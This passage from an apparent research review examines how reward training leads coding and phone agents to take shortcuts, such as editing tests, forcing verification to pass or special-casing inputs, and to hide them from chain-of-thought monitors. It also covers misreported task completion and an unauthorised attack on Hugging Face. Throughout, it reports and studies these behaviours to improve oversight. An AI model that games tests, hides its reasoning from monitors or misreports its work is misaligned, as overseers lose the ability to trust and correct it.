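Outcome training may also produce reasoning that a monitor can't interpret. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was much more legible. Larger models' reasoning tended to be less legible than that of smaller models trained the same way, and reasoning became less legible as questions got harder.

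At least some of the illegible text was apparently useful, because accuracy fell by 53% when the researchers cut the reasoning off where it became hard to read. The paper leaves open whether the rest is leftover text, an accident of training or a hidden code.

These comparisons are between finished models, and the developers' training methods differ in many ways besides the outcome reward. Claude's reasoning is legible even though it also had outcome training, so such training doesn't always produce gibberish. Still, a developer couldn't check an agent's actions against its plan if the plan were illegible.

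### How close are these tests to a broken plan?

In most of the hint tests, the reasoning and the answer agree. A model that writes a false argument for C and then answers C has hidden the reason for its choice, but if the argument counts as a plan, the model has followed it. Claude's 25% rate of mentioning hints therefore doesn't measure how often it breaks its plans. An agent that hides its reasons this way might still carry out every plan it writes.

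Some of the trained shortcuts are much closer to a broken plan. The Gemma models described a real fix and then wrote a lookup table. The models on the writing task reasoned about a word limit and then exceeded it. Claude sometimes argued for one option and chose another. In each case, training rewarded the action even though it didn't match the text. An outcome reward can therefore produce a gap between what a model writes and what it does, at least when a shortcut is easy and reliably rewarded.

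These models, however, answered immediately after reasoning. A bug-fixing agent works for dozens of steps after writing its plan, and it may depart from the plan for reasons that can't arise in a single answer, such as learning something new or running out of turns. A long task also gives the agent more chances to mention a shortcut, for example when it reads the test or prepares the edit, so it might be more candid than the short tests suggest, even if its opening plan is a poor guide to its actions.

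Guan and colleagues included agents that use tools. Their monitor did worst on tasks where the agent's tools failed and the agent could lie about having finished. They found real cases in which the agent's reasoning gave no sign of the lie, and they note that such a lie probably needs no written reasoning. On the other agent tasks, the monitor's misses that they inspected seemed to come from doubtful labels.

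But their score counts evidence that the monitor finds anywhere in the chain of thought. Suppose an agent plans to correct the calculation in nanops.py, fails several times, writes in its reasoning that it could special-case the tested input, and does so. The monitor would catch this, and the run would count as monitorable. A user who had approved the original plan and couldn't see the chain of thought would have no warning before the edit. Monitorability could therefore hold steady through training while agents departed more often from the plans they showed users.

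## When does training punish a plan for mentioning a shortcut?

Training punishes a plan for mentioning a shortcut when attempts that mention it get less reward than attempts that take it without mentioning it. A reward that depends only on the tests doesn't create that difference. Developers can create it by penalising reasoning that looks like cheating, letting a grader read the reasoning, rewarding brevity or grading the agent's final message. OpenAI and Google have each compared training with and without pressure on the reasoning, and both times the pressure made models less open about their shortcuts.

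### A cost for announcing the shortcut

In the worked example, p is the chance that the agent's plan announces the shortcut, and q is the chance that it takes the shortcut after promising a genuine fix. So far both kinds of shortcut have earned 1. Suppose that announcing it now costs c, so that an announced shortcut earns 1 − c. The average reward becomes

J = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(0.4 + 0.6q)

The slope in p is now 0.6(1 − q) − c, while the slope in q is still 0.6(1 − p). When c was zero, the slope in p could approach zero but not become negative, so training never pushed against announcements. With c = 0.3, the slope in p turns negative once q passes 0.5. From then on, training removes the announcement but not the shortcut, because an announced shortcut earns 0.7, which is less than the average attempt that promises a fix earns.

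More generally, the slope turns negative when q exceeds 1 − c/0.6. Even when c is only 0.03, this happens once the silent shortcut is routine (q above 0.95), although training then discourages announcements only weakly. When c is 0.6 or more, an announced shortcut earns no more than the 0.4 expected from a genuine fix, so training discourages announcements from the start.

The table uses the same update rule as before, gradient ascent on the two logits, and stops when the stronger habit reaches 0.99.

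| Starting habits | Cost of announcing | Announced shortcuts at the end | Silent shortcuts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10, q = 0.10 | 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.9% | 97.1% |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.01 | 0 | 99.0% | 0.01% |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.01 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 0.01% |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.4% | 98.6% |

When the two habits start out equal, a penalty of 0.3 leads the agent to hide the shortcut nearly always, whereas without the penalty it would nearly always announce it. Announcements become more common at first, reaching about 15% of attempts when q is 0.5, and then die out. The agent takes the shortcut in at least 99% of attempts with or without the penalty.

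The same penalty makes no difference to an agent that starts with q = 0.01. It takes the shortcut silently so rarely that training seldom reinforces silence, and it keeps announcing the shortcut for a reward of 0.7. Only a much larger penalty changes its behaviour. The agent that started with p = 0.01 and q = 0.10 also hardly changes, since it ended up silent about 98% of the time even without the penalty. So the penalty most affects agents that would otherwise have been open about their shortcuts.

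### A monitor whose verdict counts

The most direct way for training to punish a plan for mentioning a shortcut is to use a monitor that reads the reasoning and lowers the reward when it finds signs of cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).

OpenAI's researchers had already seen how much a model reveals when training doesn't penalise its reasoning. While they were training a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks, it found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing framework skip tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model prompted to look for cheating, caught 95% of these cases when it could read the agent's chain of thought, commands and outputs, but 60% without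 the chain of thought. In one run, the agent wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result by making a verification function always return true.

Baker and colleagues suggest that models state shortcuts openly because writing them down makes them easier to take. Once a model has written that it will try to skip some tests, skipping them becomes a more natural continuation than a genuine fix. An outcome reward will then reinforce the announcement along with the action. The worked example did not include this advantage.

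To see what a penalty does, the researchers trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, rewarding it for making all the tests in a small codebase pass. The prompt told the agent not to edit the tests, but it was still able to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it passed as submitted but failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. One agent's reward depended only on the tests. The other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

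The agent without the penalty cheated more and more as training went on, and its reasoning showed it. Halfway through, the monitor was catching almost all of its cheating from the reasoning alone. The penalised agent at first produced more genuine solutions without cheating more than the other agent. With further training it still cheated less than the other agent, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor's catch rate fell to almost zero. In a typical late attempt, its reasoning weighed a few ways to fix the problem and considered which files to look at. It then edited a test so that it would pass trivially, which its reasoning hadn't mentioned.

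The worked example goes through the same stages. If an attempt earns its reward only when the monitor stays quiet, and the monitor catches 95% of announced shortcuts, the penalty for announcing is 0.95. Starting from p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, announced shortcuts disappear faster than silent ones spread. The total share of attempts that use a shortcut falls from 10.9% to about 4.5%, so stopping there would leave a better agent. With further training, silent shortcuts take over. The example ends worse than the experiment, partly because its agent can't get better at genuine fixes.

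Knowing when to stop is the hard part. Baker and colleagues could detect cheating in their environment without relying on the monitor. They let each agent produce up to 32 solutions per task and kept the first one the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly for the penalised agent and stayed low for the other. Without an independent measure, a developer who saw the monitor raising fewer alarms could not tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or had stopped mentioning it.

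Editing a test is a very simple way to cheat. Baker and colleagues think a model may find it harder to hide cheating so complex that it has to reason through it. A monitor that also read the agent's actions would have caught some of these edits.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of concealment in a different model, as a starting point for work on repairing concealed reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass the visible tests on short Python problems while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The version they picked cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the solutions that didn't cheat. They picked this version because it concealed so much, so the figures show how far concealment can go, not how often it happens.

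### A grader that can read the reasoning

Training can punish a plan for mentioning a shortcut even when the developer isn't looking for cheating. A grader that scores the quality of a solution may well give a lower score if the agent writes, just above the code, that it intends to special-case the tested input.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its frontier model of that name, describes a small test of this, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's thoughts were visible to the reward process. Over the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts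 were not visible to the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If those solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly stated ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell by much more than openly stated hacks did. The model may have kept describing its hacks in milder words, or the two measures may count different things.

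Google took the comparison as evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the model to mention hacking less. That seems right, but the comparison involves only one small run of each kind. Yan and Hewitt's coding results varied widely between random seeds, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally graded models' reasoning, and the effects in those cases are less clear. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported that the error affected several earlier models but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI shared a draft and changed it to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

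The worked example suggests why partial exposure might have no visible effect. If announcing a shortcut carried a penalty of 0.3 in the 8% or so of attempts that Anthropic's error exposed, and none elsewhere, the average penalty would be 0.024, and training would discourage announcements only once q passed 0.96. This assumes that the model can't tell which attempts the grader will read, and that the grader marks down admissions at all. A grader that only compares the answer with a reference solution may not.

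### Brevity and grading the output

Developers also reward short reasoning because it is cheaper to run. Anwar and colleagues measured the side effects by training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a length penalty tied to getting the answer right. A judge model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer and how easily a person could follow it. The combined score on hard science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. It also fell on competition maths (3.869 to 3.628) and slightly on a broader set of exam questions (3.958 to 3.872).

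These losses are modest, and the score doesn't measure whether a model admits to shortcuts. At the start of a task, a length penalty may not discourage candour, because "I'll special-case the input from the bug report" is about as short as "I'll correct the calculation" and much shorter than an invented analysis of the bug. The penalty is more likely to discourage candour later, when an agent that promised a fix has failed several times and is about to special-case the input. Explaining the change takes extra sentences, and the penalty grows with each one. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed cost-cutting among the incentives to put pressure on reasoning, but said they had not yet found shorter reasoning to be a problem and were watching for it.

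Korbak and colleagues warn that grading only the final output can also affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Baker and colleagues raise the same possibility for training that makes outputs comply with usage policies. Neither paper includes an experiment testing this.

Output grading can also affect the plan through the plan term of the training update, which credits a plan with the reward its attempts receive. Suppose a grader reads only the agent's closing message, not its plan, and deducts 0.5 if the agent admits to a shortcut there. An agent that announced the shortcut in its plan might also admit it at the end, say in 60% of cases, because the closing message continues the same text. An agent that took the shortcut without announcing it might never admit it. Announcing the shortcut in the plan then lowers the reward by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average, as in the table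 above.

Baker and colleagues describe two weaker pressures. If people choose between responses after seeing a summary of the reasoning, their choices may reward reasoning that reads well. When developers use a monitor only to find and patch flaws in the training environments, they remove the hacks that models write about, but hacks that models never mention still earn reward. OpenAI used a monitor this way in its frontier runs, and Baker and colleagues found no evidence that it made models more secretive.

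### Is the grading to blame, or the outcome reward?

In both experiments, the models learned to hide their shortcuts only when training also graded their reasoning. Baker and colleagues' unpenalised agent had the same tests and the same easy way to cheat, and it became more open as training went on. In Google's comparison run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The outcome reward still explains why the models took the shortcuts.

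In other experiments, models trained on outcome rewards took shortcuts without mentioning them, even though nobody graded their reasoning, as in Chen and colleagues' planted exploits and Yan and Hewitt's false rewards. The type of task may explain the difference. Copying an answer from metadata takes no reasoning, whereas an agent that has to find the tests and work out what they check has many chances to write down what it is doing. The models also had different habits to begin with, which could also explain it. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require training the same model on both kinds of task.

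*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) presents a theoretical analysis of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If breaking a rule still earns more reward on average after the penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. Baum argues that a similar incentive favours motivated reasoning, even when the reward doesn't directly evaluate the reasoning.

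A variation on the bug-fixing example illustrates the claim about motivated reasoning. Suppose earlier safety training has made the agent hesitate. After writing "special-casing this input would be cheating", it special-cases the input only 20% of the time and otherwise tries a genuine fix. After writing "special-casing this input is a reasonable repair", it does so 90% of the time. With the same rewards as before, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 after the honest description and 0.94 after the rationalisation. The outcome reward therefore reinforces the rationalisation even though no grader reads the plan.

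Such an agent would have high plan adherence because it does what it wrote, but its plan describes a cheat as a repair. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that rationalised reasoning of this sort can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. How much training favours such an agent would depend on whether its reluctance to cheat really is tied to its wording, and Baum analyses the incentives without measuring the effect.

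### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, and to keep them for monitoring. After seeing a form of process supervision teach an agent to hide its intentions, they recommend keeping some outcome-based supervision so that models can reason freely. Earlier AI safety researchers had often preferred process supervision to outcome rewards because it ties a model to reasoning that people endorse, and the research organisation Ought called it "safety by construction".

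The benefit is a chance to notice misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman cite an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the attack, but it wasn't running at the time.

Following the advice has several drawbacks, which Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. Developers give up the early improvement that the penalised agent showed, and they may have to accept longer and more expensive reasoning. They also can't comfortably show raw reasoning to users, because an unrestricted chain of thought may contain dangerous information or offensive text. Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model write a summary for users instead.

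The larger drawback is that the shortcuts remain. A monitor outside the reward can only flag them, and somebody then has to fix the environment. In OpenAI's frontier run, the two widespread tricks quickly declined after developers patched the flaws. Filtering the finished agent's solutions is less promising, because midway through training the unpenalised agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment often produced no solution that passed the monitor in 32 tries.

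Korbak and colleagues share the worry about direct supervision but don't want an unconditional rule against it. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision could substantially improve alignment, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement. They also suggest returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor during training. Developers can follow either suggestion only if they can measure the loss of monitorability. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, measuring it required a kind of cheating that a program could detect.

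The advice is also hard to follow reliably, as the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring chains of thought, so protecting them was not one of the company's top priorities. Davies and Bearman describe a coordination problem, in which each developer may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of following the advice without some assurance that its competitors will too. They recommend that developers publish measurements and give qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none reported all five of the indicators they propose. Even if every developer followed the advice perfectly, reasoning would not stay readable indefinitely, since OpenAI has linked part of the decline to pretraining and architecture.

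A rule about chains of thought doesn't cover the plans that agents post for approval. Developers have good reasons to grade those plans, because users want them to be clear and sensible, and a plan like "I'll special-case the input from the bug report" deserves a low grade. But if the special-cased code still passes the tests, the agent can avoid the low grade by posting a better plan and then writing the same code.

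## Do rewards for following the plan work?

A reward for following the plan can make an agent's actions match its stated plan more often, and at a modest weight it reduces task success only slightly. But no published test has shown that such a reward stops an agent from taking a shortcut that earns more than doing the task honestly. Adding one to the worked example suggests that it isn't enough, because an agent can collect the reward by announcing the shortcut in its plan and then taking it.

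### From correct steps to kept plans

Process supervision of language models began with mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguished wrong final answers from wrong working. Outcome feedback reduced wrong answers with relatively little labelling, but reducing wrong working took process feedback or something close to it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then compared scoring models trained on judgements of each step with scoring models trained on whole solutions, and the step-trained models did better at every amount of data. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), there were 800,000 step judgements, and the resulting system solved 78% of a set of competition problems. The judgements recorded whether each step was correct. A correct step can have nothing to do with the plan, so rewarding correct steps doesn't reward following the plan.

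Several later process rewards for planning also do not reward adherence to the plan. *Plan Then Action* (2025) rewards a plan by the share of its sampled continuations that reach the right answer. This share estimates M(z), the average reward of attempts that begin with plan z, so rewarding it strengthens a pressure that outcome training already applies. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) rewards a planner for complete tool use without checking the final answer, and reports 8–12% better planning.

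*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcome reward but divides it unevenly among an attempt's steps, using hints drawn from successful attempts at the same task. The method beat GRPO by 10.6% on average. Every step's credit still has the same sign as the whole attempt's advantage, so when an agent passes the tests by silently taking a shortcut, training reinforces both the shortcut and the stated plan it didn't follow.

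### Scoring actions against a supplied plan

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to act as both planner and executor on household, crafting, word and navigation tasks. In Stage 1, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the plans and the model in training learned to carry them out. DeepSeek-V3 also judged each action against the current step of the plan. It gave 2 points for full compliance, 1 for partial compliance (for example, using only one of several suggested tools) and 0 for none. The reward was

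R = format + adherence + completion

with each part normalised before the sum. Stage 2 rewarded the model for writing good plans, and Stage 3 rewarded only format and completion.

In Lu and colleagues' training curves for Llama-3.1-8B, the adherence score rose markedly during Stage 1, then held steady and even grew slightly after the adherence reward stopped. This suggests that a model can keep following plans during further training without that reward. But Stage 2 also rewarded plans that were easy for the executor to follow, so part of the stability may come from plans changing to match the executor's actions.

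Averaged over three models, the final task score was 69.6 out of 100 with all three stages and 66.7 without Stage 1, a relative drop of 4.2%. Stage 1 rewarded correct format and task completion as well as adherence to the plan, so the adherence reward may explain only part of the drop. Leaving out Stage 2 lowered the score by about as much.

Because another model wrote the Stage 1 plans, the model in training couldn't raise its score by changing the plan. But this teaches an agent to follow instructions, which is different from following a plan it wrote itself. The planner also rewrites all the remaining steps after every action. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, success was 68% with this schedule, 63% when the planner updated the plan every two steps, and 53% when it did so every five. The agent therefore did best when each plan applied to only one action, and a user who approved the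 opening plan would have learned little about the tenth action.

### Scoring words against words

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent lists sub-questions in order. For each one it then thinks, issues a search and summarises the results. The plan reward measures the word overlap between each sub-question pₖ and the thinking tₖ that the agent writes for it:

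S = (1/K) · Σₖ F1(pₖ, tₖ)

R_plan = 1 if S > 0.25, otherwise S

F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The agent receives 0.1 · R_plan and a similar small reward for format only if its answer shares no words with the correct one.

This reward compares the plan with the agent's thinking and leaves out its search queries. It also doesn't distinguish agreement from denial. In one of the paper's examples, the sub-question is "Determine the name of the ship used by this team leader". The agent's thinking repeats most of it and scores about 0.64. If the agent had written "I don't need to find the name of the ship used by this team leader", it would have scored about 0.77.

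The threshold is meant to discourage copying. When Qian and colleagues rewarded the raw overlap, the model began to copy its plan word for word into its thinking, and training collapsed at around step 90. With the threshold, training was stable. Removing the plan reward lowered accuracy on multi-step questions from 0.370 to 0.353 in a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 0.369 to 0.344 in its instruction-tuned version. The gains from the plan reward are small but consistent, and they don't show whether the agents' searches followed their plans more closely.

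Rewarding plan-following only in failed attempts keeps the reward from interfering with correct answers. It also gives GRPO something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. But a successful attempt earns the same reward whether or not the agent followed its plan.

### Scoring thoughts against actions

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, did compare words with actions. Their 8-billion-parameter agent operates phone apps and writes a thought before each action. Its reward is

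R = 0.85 · (match with the correct action) + 0.15 · (s + 1)/2

where s runs from −1, if the thought and the action contradict each other, to 1, if they agree. Fixed rules look in the thought for an intention such as typing, scrolling or going back, and check that the action is of that type. They also compare details such as the text to be typed or the direction of a swipe.

By these rules, the model's thoughts and actions agreed in 40.1% of steps before Hu and colleagues trained it, and in 71.0% after it was trained to imitate good examples. Using GRPO to reward only correct actions left agreement nearly unchanged, at 71.7%. With the consistency reward, agreement rose to 82.7%, and outright contradictions fell from 26.7% to 16.3%.

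The 71.7% figure also shows that outcome training, which didn't score the thoughts, neither widened nor closed the gap in this agent, although nothing in the training tasks favoured taking a shortcut without mentioning it. The gain from the consistency reward is harder to interpret because the same rules supplied both the reward and the measurement. As described, the rules don't check which button a tap hits, so an agent that wrote "tap Confirm" and tapped "Cancel" would probably pass. Qu and colleagues found that such wrong-target errors made up more than a third of mismatches in another phone agent.

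The effect on task success was small and mixed. Success fell from 66.1% to 64.4% on ordinary steps and rose from 76.8% to 78.3% on "trap" steps. In trap steps, the researchers had hidden part of the screen or changed the instruction so that the agent should back out. The test set had 954 ordinary steps and 677 traps, so the agent failed about 17 more ordinary steps and handled about 10 more traps correctly. With a modified version of GRPO, both changes went in the same direction.

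The weight given to consistency mattered much more. Success on ordinary steps was 60.4% when consistency made up half of the reward, but 5.7% when it made up all of it. In the second case, the agent chose the right type of action on 98% of the traps, apparently because it had learned to back out of almost everything and to write beforehand that it would.

### How large a bonus would it take?

We lack an experiment on a tempting shortcut, but we can use the worked example instead. Suppose training adds a bonus b when the agent's actions match its stated plan and subtracts a penalty c when the plan announces the shortcut. A genuine fix still passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes.

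| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Promises a fix and attempts it | 0.4 + b |
| Announces the shortcut and takes it | 1 + b − c |
| Promises a fix and takes the shortcut | 1 |

The honest fix earns more than the silent shortcut only if b exceeds 0.6, and more than the announced shortcut only if c exceeds 0.6. The bonus doesn't affect the second comparison, because an agent that announces a shortcut and takes it has also followed its plan.

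| b | c | Honest fix | Announced shortcut | Silent shortcut | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Announced shortcut |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Silent shortcut |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The two shortcuts tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Announced shortcut |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Silent shortcut |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Honest fix |

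A bonus for following the plan, without a penalty for shortcuts, therefore favours shortcuts that are disclosed in the plan. These are better than hidden ones for a user who reads the plan before approving it, but the code still special-cases the tested input.

Training may also take a long time to get there. With p as the chance of announcing the shortcut and q as the chance of taking it after promising a fix, the average reward is

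J = p(1 + b − c) + (1 − p)[q + (1 − q)(0.4 + b)]

Its slope is (0.6 − c) − (0.6 − b)q in p and (0.6 − b)(1 − p) in q. If b is 0.3 and c is 0, both slopes are positive, so at first training makes both habits more common. Starting from p = 0.01 and q = 0.10, with the same update rule as before, silent shortcuts grow to about 94% of attempts before announced ones overtake them. Announced shortcuts need about seven times as much training as silent ones did to reach half of all attempts. If the developer stopped training early, the agent would be less candid than at the start, despite the bonus.

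Published rewards imply very different values of b. In PilotRL, adherence counted about as much as completing the task, so b was roughly 1. Hu and colleagues gave 0.15 for full consistency and 0.85 for the correct action, so b ≈ 0.18. Qian and colleagues gave a plan reward of 0.1, and only after a failure. Under such a rule, the honest fix, which fails 60% of the time, would earn 0.4 + 0.6b on average. That is 0.46 when b = 0.1, and the fix would beat the silent shortcut only if b exceeded 1.

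The threshold of 0.6 is 1 minus the chance that a genuine fix passes, so it changes with the task. If the agent can fix a bug 95% of the time, b and c only need to exceed 0.05, but if it can fix the bug 5% of the time, both need to exceed 0.95. The incentive to take a shortcut is strongest on the hardest tasks, where a bonus chosen for typical tasks is too small. But with a bonus of 0.95, an agent that carries out a plan that fixes nothing earns almost as much as one that passes the tests by a silent shortcut.

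### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the checker has recognised every broken promise. If it mistakes a silent shortcut for a kept promise a fraction f of the time, the silent shortcut earns 1 + fb on average, and the honest fix wins only if

b(1 − f) > 0.6

The bonus b has to exceed 0.75 when f = 0.2, 1.2 when f = 0.5, and 6 when f = 0.9. If the checker also rejects a fraction e of honest fixes, the condition becomes b(1 − e − f) > 0.6, and no bonus works if e + f is 1 or more.

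In Lu and colleagues' study, human checkers agreed with about 98% of the 540 DeepSeek-V3 judgements they reviewed. This suggests the judge is reliable in ordinary use, but f can grow during training. An attempt whose silent shortcut fools the checker earns more reward than one whose shortcut doesn't, so training reinforces whatever fooled the checker.

Judges that read an agent's own account of its work seem especially easy to mislead. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs of web agents and left the actions and the websites' responses unchanged. This alone raised leading judge models' false-pass rates by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did, and neither better prompts nor more computing time for the judge fully solved the problem. If a false-pass rate rose by 90%, from 20% to 38%, the bonus needed in the example would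 rise from 0.75 to about 0.97.

The researchers wrote those manipulations themselves, so the result shows that a judge can miss them, but not that an agent will learn to write them. An agent has fewer ways to mislead a checker that sees only the plan and the actions. In PilotRL, the judge's instructions list the task, the plan, the step number and the agent's action as inputs. For bug fixing, a checker would also have to understand the code well enough to notice that an edit described as "correct the calculation" adds a special case for one input.

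### Bent, vague and rigid plans

Even a checker that never makes a mistake can reward the wrong thing, because an agent can make its plan and actions match by changing either one. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to consistency scores because a plan can score higher by justifying a wrong action. In the gradient from the worked example, the bonus becomes part of M(z), so plans that are easy for the agent to follow become more common.

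Whether it matters that the plan changes to match the action depends on why they disagreed. If the agent was always going to special-case the input, a plan that includes the special case is more accurate. If the agent meant to tap "Confirm" and hit "Cancel" by accident, the plan was right, and rewarding agreement may teach the agent to write "Cancel" next time. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the correct action most of the weight, and their run without that weighting shows how far the plan can shift to match the action.

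Vague plans are harder to deal with. "I'll fix the bug in nanops.py" describes both a real fix and a special case, so the agent can take the shortcut without announcing it and still get the bonus. With b = c = 0.7, a vague plan followed by the shortcut earns 1.7 and an honest fix earns 1.1. Raising b doesn't help, because both get the bonus. The designer would also have to deduct more than 0.6 for vagueness, which requires a checker that can detect when a plan is too vague.

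Hu and colleagues give a vague thought a neutral score worth 0.075 of the total reward, compared with 0.15 for clear agreement and 0 for a contradiction. An agent that is unsure what it will do therefore gains by staying vague. In their experiment, however, only about 1% to 2.5% of steps had unclear thoughts. Qian and colleagues saw something similar in one instruction-tuned model, which wrote plans in the right format and then filled its thinking with generic text that ignored the sub-questions. They attribute this to the model exploring too little to find anything better, so it may not have been a response to the reward.

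A bonus can also make an agent stick to its plan too closely, and a poor plan can be worse than none. Suppose the agent's first test shows that the fault is in a different file from the one it planned to edit. With b = 0.7, it earns 0.7 by carrying out the useless plan anyway. If it abandons the plan for a fix that works half the time, it earns 0.5 on average.

The natural remedy is to count a plan as kept if the agent revises it in writing before it acts. Switching files then earns 1.2. But an agent that can revise its plan at any time, as in PilotRL, can also announce a shortcut just before taking it. This is more candid than taking the shortcut silently, and an automated checker could catch it in time, but the user would have approved a different plan. The checker could require a reason for each revision, as the judge designed by Jia and colleagues does, but this would give the agent one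 more text to learn to write well.

### Grading the declared plan and leaving private reasoning alone

The example needs a penalty for announcing shortcuts, but in Baker and colleagues' experiment, a penalty of that kind taught the agent to hide them. One way to limit the harm would be to apply the bonus and the penalty only to a plan the agent declares before acting, and to keep its private chain of thought out of every reward. A monitor would read the private reasoning, but its verdict would not be used in training.

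This gives a developer two chances to notice that an agent didn't do what it said it would. With b = c = 0.7 and a checker that misses 20% of silent shortcuts, b(1 − f) is 0.56, just short of 0.6. A silent shortcut earns 1.14 and an honest fix 1.10, so training would slowly favour the shortcut. If the agent wrote only one text and that text was graded, it would have little reason to mention the shortcut. With an ungraded private text, it might still write "I'll special-case this and say I corrected the calculation", and the monitor could flag it.

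In that case the gap has only moved, from between the plan and the action to between the private reasoning and the declared plan. Some models can already produce this kind of mismatch. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes samples in which a model noted in its reasoning that the user couldn't see it, then told the user something different. In one, the reasoning included a statement that the model had left Einstein off a list of great scientists out of resentment. These are a few striking samples of models explaining past choices, and they don't show how often a model would do this with a plan or whether training on declared plans would make it more common.

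A gap between an agent's declared plan and its private reasoning is easier for overseers to deal with than a gap between its plan and a long series of commands, because a monitor can compare the plan with the reasoning before the agent acts. But a user who sees just the declared plan benefits only if the monitor can stop the agent, and the training would have rewarded the agent for keeping two accounts of its work.

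The agent's private reasoning may also become less candid because, as Korbak and colleagues warn, grading one kind of output can change the others. Penalizing admissions in the closing message can discourage the agent from announcing a shortcut in its plan, and penalizing the declared plan can likewise discourage it from reasoning openly about the shortcut. That pressure lasts until the agent stops writing the thought down or learns to keep it out of the declared plan. If the agent special-cases the input without reasoning about it in writing, the monitor cannot detect the shortcut from its reasoning.

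None of the adherence experiments tested this arrangement. Qian and colleagues and Hu and colleagues graded the thinking itself, which the proposal would protect. PilotRL comes closest because its judge compared actions with a separate plan, but Lu and colleagues studied task performance and didn't check whether the executor's thoughts stayed honest.

A direct test would use coding tasks where a program can detect cheating without help from the monitor, as in Baker and colleagues' environment. Researchers would train one copy of a model on test results alone and another with the bonus and penalty on its declared plans. They would then compare how often each copy cheats and how often the monitor catches it from the private reasoning. If cheating fell and the catch rate held, the method worked. If the declared plans improved but the agent cheated as often as before, the reward only taught it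 to write better plans.

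## Can training tie plan and action without grading the plan's wording?

Training can make an agent act on its own words more often without a grader that judges those words. Developers can avoid penalizing a correct plan when the action after it was wrong, score each action against the evidence the agent has gathered, or reward reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. These methods have worked on short tasks, mostly in small models. Only the last method has been tested on a model that hid its shortcuts. It cut the share of attempts with an undetected shortcut from about 85% to 17%, but the model still cheated in about a quarter of its attempts.

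### Sparing a correct plan and repairing the action

When a phone agent writes "tap the + button" and then opens a different app, GRPO makes the correct plan less likely along with the wrong action, because both share the same advantage. Cai and colleagues designed PACT to prevent this. PACT keeps the ordinary reward for correct actions and adds no bonus for following the plan.

PACT needs an annotated correct action for every training step. It works as follows:

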